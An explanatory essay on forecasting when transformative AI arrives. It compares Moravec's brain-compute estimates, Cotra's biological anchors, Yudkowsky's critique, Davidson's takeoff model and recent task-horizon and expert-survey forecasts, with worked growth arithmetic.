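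Moravec expected human-like reasoning to come last, once conventional AI programs could draw on a robot's model of the world. Language models learned to write code and solve hard mathematical problems without a robot.

In 2008 he described what would prove him wrong. If computers became powerful enough to match a whole brain but still lacked some animal or human skill, researchers would have to look for a fundamental ability that brains have and computers lack. He saw no evidence for one. An H100 now exceeds his estimate of the brain's computing power if low-precision arithmetic counts, and robots still can't match a child's dexterity. That nominally meets his condition, but what robots lack could be something mundane, such as a sense of touch or enough practice.

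It could also be training. One of the questions in Gwern's list, which language models helped to draft, points out that Moravec mostly priced the power to run a mind, whereas modern AI spends enormous amounts on training so that the finished system is cheap to run. A computer with Moravec's 10¹⁴ operations a second would need

10²⁵ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹¹ seconds, or about 3,200 years

for a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP. The home computer he predicted can run a capable system but couldn't have produced it.

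### Cotra's anchors

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, tried to fix this in a 2020 draft report. She asked when somebody could afford to *train* a transformative AI, meaning one that would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Since nobody knew how much compute that would take, she used several quantities from biology as guesses, called "biological anchors", and gave each a weight.

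The lifetime anchor is the computation a human brain does between birth and adulthood. The neural network anchors, which got most of the weight, are the compute needed to train a network about as large as a brain with the methods of the day. The evolution anchor is the compute needed to repeat the evolutionary search that produced humans. It is the only anchor that estimates the compute needed for trial and error at its most wasteful, with no researcher choosing what to try next.

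For that anchor, Cotra estimated how much computing all the nervous systems in our ancestors' populations did per second at a typical moment, most of it in creatures as small as worms. Multiplying that by a billion years of evolution gave about 10⁴¹ FLOP. Shulman and Bostrom's middle estimate, 10³⁷ FLOP/s for a year, is about 3 × 10⁴⁴ FLOP. That is about 3,000 times as much, mainly because they counted far more neurons.

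A training run of 10²⁵ FLOP costs about $22 million, so one of 10⁴¹ would cost 10¹⁶ times as much, or around two billion years of the world's present economic output. Cotra gave this anchor only about a tenth of the weight. It is useful mostly as an upper limit, since engineers who watch their experiments should need far fewer trials than natural selection did. Like Moravec's argument from 10¹⁸ trials, it is weakened by the possibility that our own evolution was lucky.

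Even so, the gap to the ceiling shrinks quickly if computing power and methods keep improving. If the largest training run today is 10²⁷ FLOP, the gap is 14 powers of ten.

| Growth of training compute per year | Improvement in algorithms per year | Years to the evolution anchor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 times | 3 times | 13 |
| 2 times | 3 times | 18 |
| None | 3 times | 29 |
| 1.3 times | 1.3 times | 61 |

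The third row is probably too optimistic, because algorithms might improve more slowly if researchers had no new chips for experiments. The last row is close to Cotra's long-run assumptions. She expected the price of computing to halve about every two and a half years and the compute needed for a given result to halve every two to three years. She also expected rising budgets to add extra growth for as long as they could rise.

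Her median date for transformative AI was around 2050. In 2022 she moved it to about 2040, partly because she had lowered the bar to systems that could speed up research and because she thought shorter kinds of training might be enough. Her biggest error now looks like her assumption that better algorithms would halve the computing power needed every two and a half years. Most estimates since then put the improvement at threefold a year or more. Over five years, a threefold annual improvement compounds to 243-fold, compared with fourfold under her assumption.

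### Yudkowsky's missing graphs

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), has argued for decades that advanced AI is dangerous. He attacked the whole method in an imaginary dialogue (MIRI, 2021), in which he argues in turn with Moravec in 1988, Kurzweil in the early 2000s and someone who has added up all the computation in evolution.

He accepts that computing power grows along a fairly regular line. But the date also depends on how much researchers know about building minds, and on how much compute a given level of knowledge requires. In symbols, AI becomes possible in the first year t when

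C(t) ≥ R(K(t))

where C is the compute available, K is knowledge and R is the compute needed with that knowledge. Moravec had a graph for C. Nobody has one for K or R, and without them the most we can say is that the two sides will meet one day, since C keeps rising and R keeps falling. If compute grows more slowly, they meet later, but we couldn't have said when they would meet in the first place.

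Yudkowsky argues that knowing the human brain's computing power doesn't help predict when AI will arrive, because evolution and engineers use computation so differently. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AI will arrive when computers get 20 watts of electricity. In his view, a forecast based on computation seems more reasonable only because we understand so little about how either evolution or engineers use it. He makes the same objection to the evolution anchor, even though it includes the computation needed to find the brain's design, which Moravec left out.

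Yudkowsky lets his Moravec answer back. The estimate might be wrong by a factor of a thousand, this Moravec says, but that is only ten years of progress in chips, so 2000 to 2020 is still a bold and useful forecast. Yudkowsky replies that if computers were really as good as brains of the same power, supercomputers should already match the vision and agility of a spider. The story of the missing lizard robots bears him out. (He also includes a teenager who wrote in 1999 that the most realistic date for a self-improving AI was 2020. The teenager was Yudkowsky himself.)

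His critics have a better reply than the one he wrote for Moravec. Each method seems to work well over a certain range of computing power and then improve little, and researchers have usually found a new method by the time they have enough compute to need it. If that pattern holds, R falls fairly regularly, and we can measure its fall as we do the price of chips. Biology might then serve as an upper limit, because evolution found a design that works and engineers can be expected to do at least as well with the same resources.

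This is a numerical version of the discovery claim. We now have a rough graph of algorithmic progress, one of Yudkowsky's missing quantities, though estimates range from twofold to several hundredfold a year. The starting point of R is still unknown. If training compute grows fourfold a year and algorithms improve threefold, an error of ten orders of magnitude in R moves the forecast date by about nine years, compared with 21 years if only the algorithms improve. The method is therefore much more useful than Yudkowsky thinks when compute is growing fast, but he is nearly right to think it useless when compute is not.

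### Forecasts that count the experiments

Moravec and Cotra both assumed that software would improve over time, without modelling the research that improves it. Newer models are meant to include that research. Davidson, writing for Open Philanthropy in 2023, started from a training compute requirement like Cotra's. His best guess was that training an AI to do every task a person can do at a desk would take 10³⁶ FLOP with the methods of 2020. He estimated that an AI that could do a fifth of those tasks, weighted by their economic value, would need about a ten-thousandth of that.

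The model then runs in a loop. More training compute lets AI take over more tasks, including some of the research on chips and algorithms. That research also needs compute for experiments, and it makes the next round of training more effective. Davidson thought there was about an even chance that AI would go from doing a fifth of the tasks to doing all of them in less than three years.

A simple growth calculation gives a result close to this. If chips, spending and algorithms together produce twelvefold growth each year, a 10,000-fold increase takes 3.7 years. If compute stops growing but algorithmic efficiency still triples each year, it takes 8.4 years. In Davidson's model, a compute slowdown delays progress more than this calculation suggests because researchers also lose experiments that would have improved the algorithms, though AI workers make up for some of the loss.

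The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group known for the scenario *AI 2027*, models research in more detail, combining coding labour with compute for experiments and then accounting for research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments to run. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) puts the doubling time of METR's task horizon at four to four and a half months. A task horizon is the length of task that a model completes at a set success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In a model of this kind, the timing of a slowdown in compute growth matters as well as its size. If growth slows before agents can do most of the research, the forecast date moves much later. If it slows afterwards, the agents may be able to keep making progress by choosing better experiments, but how much they could make depends on the elasticity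 of substitution, which nobody has measured.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, took the opposite assumption, that better algorithms depend on compute and that AI researchers can't set off an acceleration by themselves. They start from the fact that compute and the task horizon both grew at a steady rate from 2019 to 2025. A simple version of their argument is

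H = (C × A)^k

growth of H = k × (growth of C + growth of A)

where H is the task horizon, C is training compute, A is the efficiency of the algorithms and k is a constant. If companies discover better algorithms by spending compute, then over time A grows in proportion to C, and so H does too. Halving the growth of compute halves the growth of the horizon.

In an illustrative case, the horizon doubles every four months while compute quadruples every year. Going from eight-hour tasks to 160-hour tasks, about a month's work, then takes 4.3 doublings, or 17 months. If compute only doubles each year, the horizon doubles every eight months and the same step takes 35 months. Whitfill and his co-authors used OpenAI's projections, in which compute grows more slowly in later years. They found that models would reach one-month tasks, at 80% reliability, seven years later than if the trend continued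 unchanged.

Seven years is a very large correction for this kind of forecast, and it follows almost entirely from the assumption that algorithmic progress depends on compute. The steady growth up to 2025 can't confirm that assumption, because the number of researchers was also growing steadily. But anyone who simply extends the task-horizon trend is assuming, whether or not they say so, that compute will keep growing as it has.

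Many experts expect a much later date than any of these models suggest. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts in April and May 2026 and published the answers in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The panel's median forecast was an 80% chance that most of its members will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. Assuming it arrives by then, the median date was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, who are people with excellent records of prediction.

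Some of the gap comes from different definitions. The panel's standard was a system better than nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, which is a much higher bar than completing a month-long software task. The institute has also said that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. The panel's median isn't calculated from a growth rate that we could change, so we can't work out how much later than 2050 the experts' forecast would be if the supply of chips stopped growing, or how many of them already expect that to happen.
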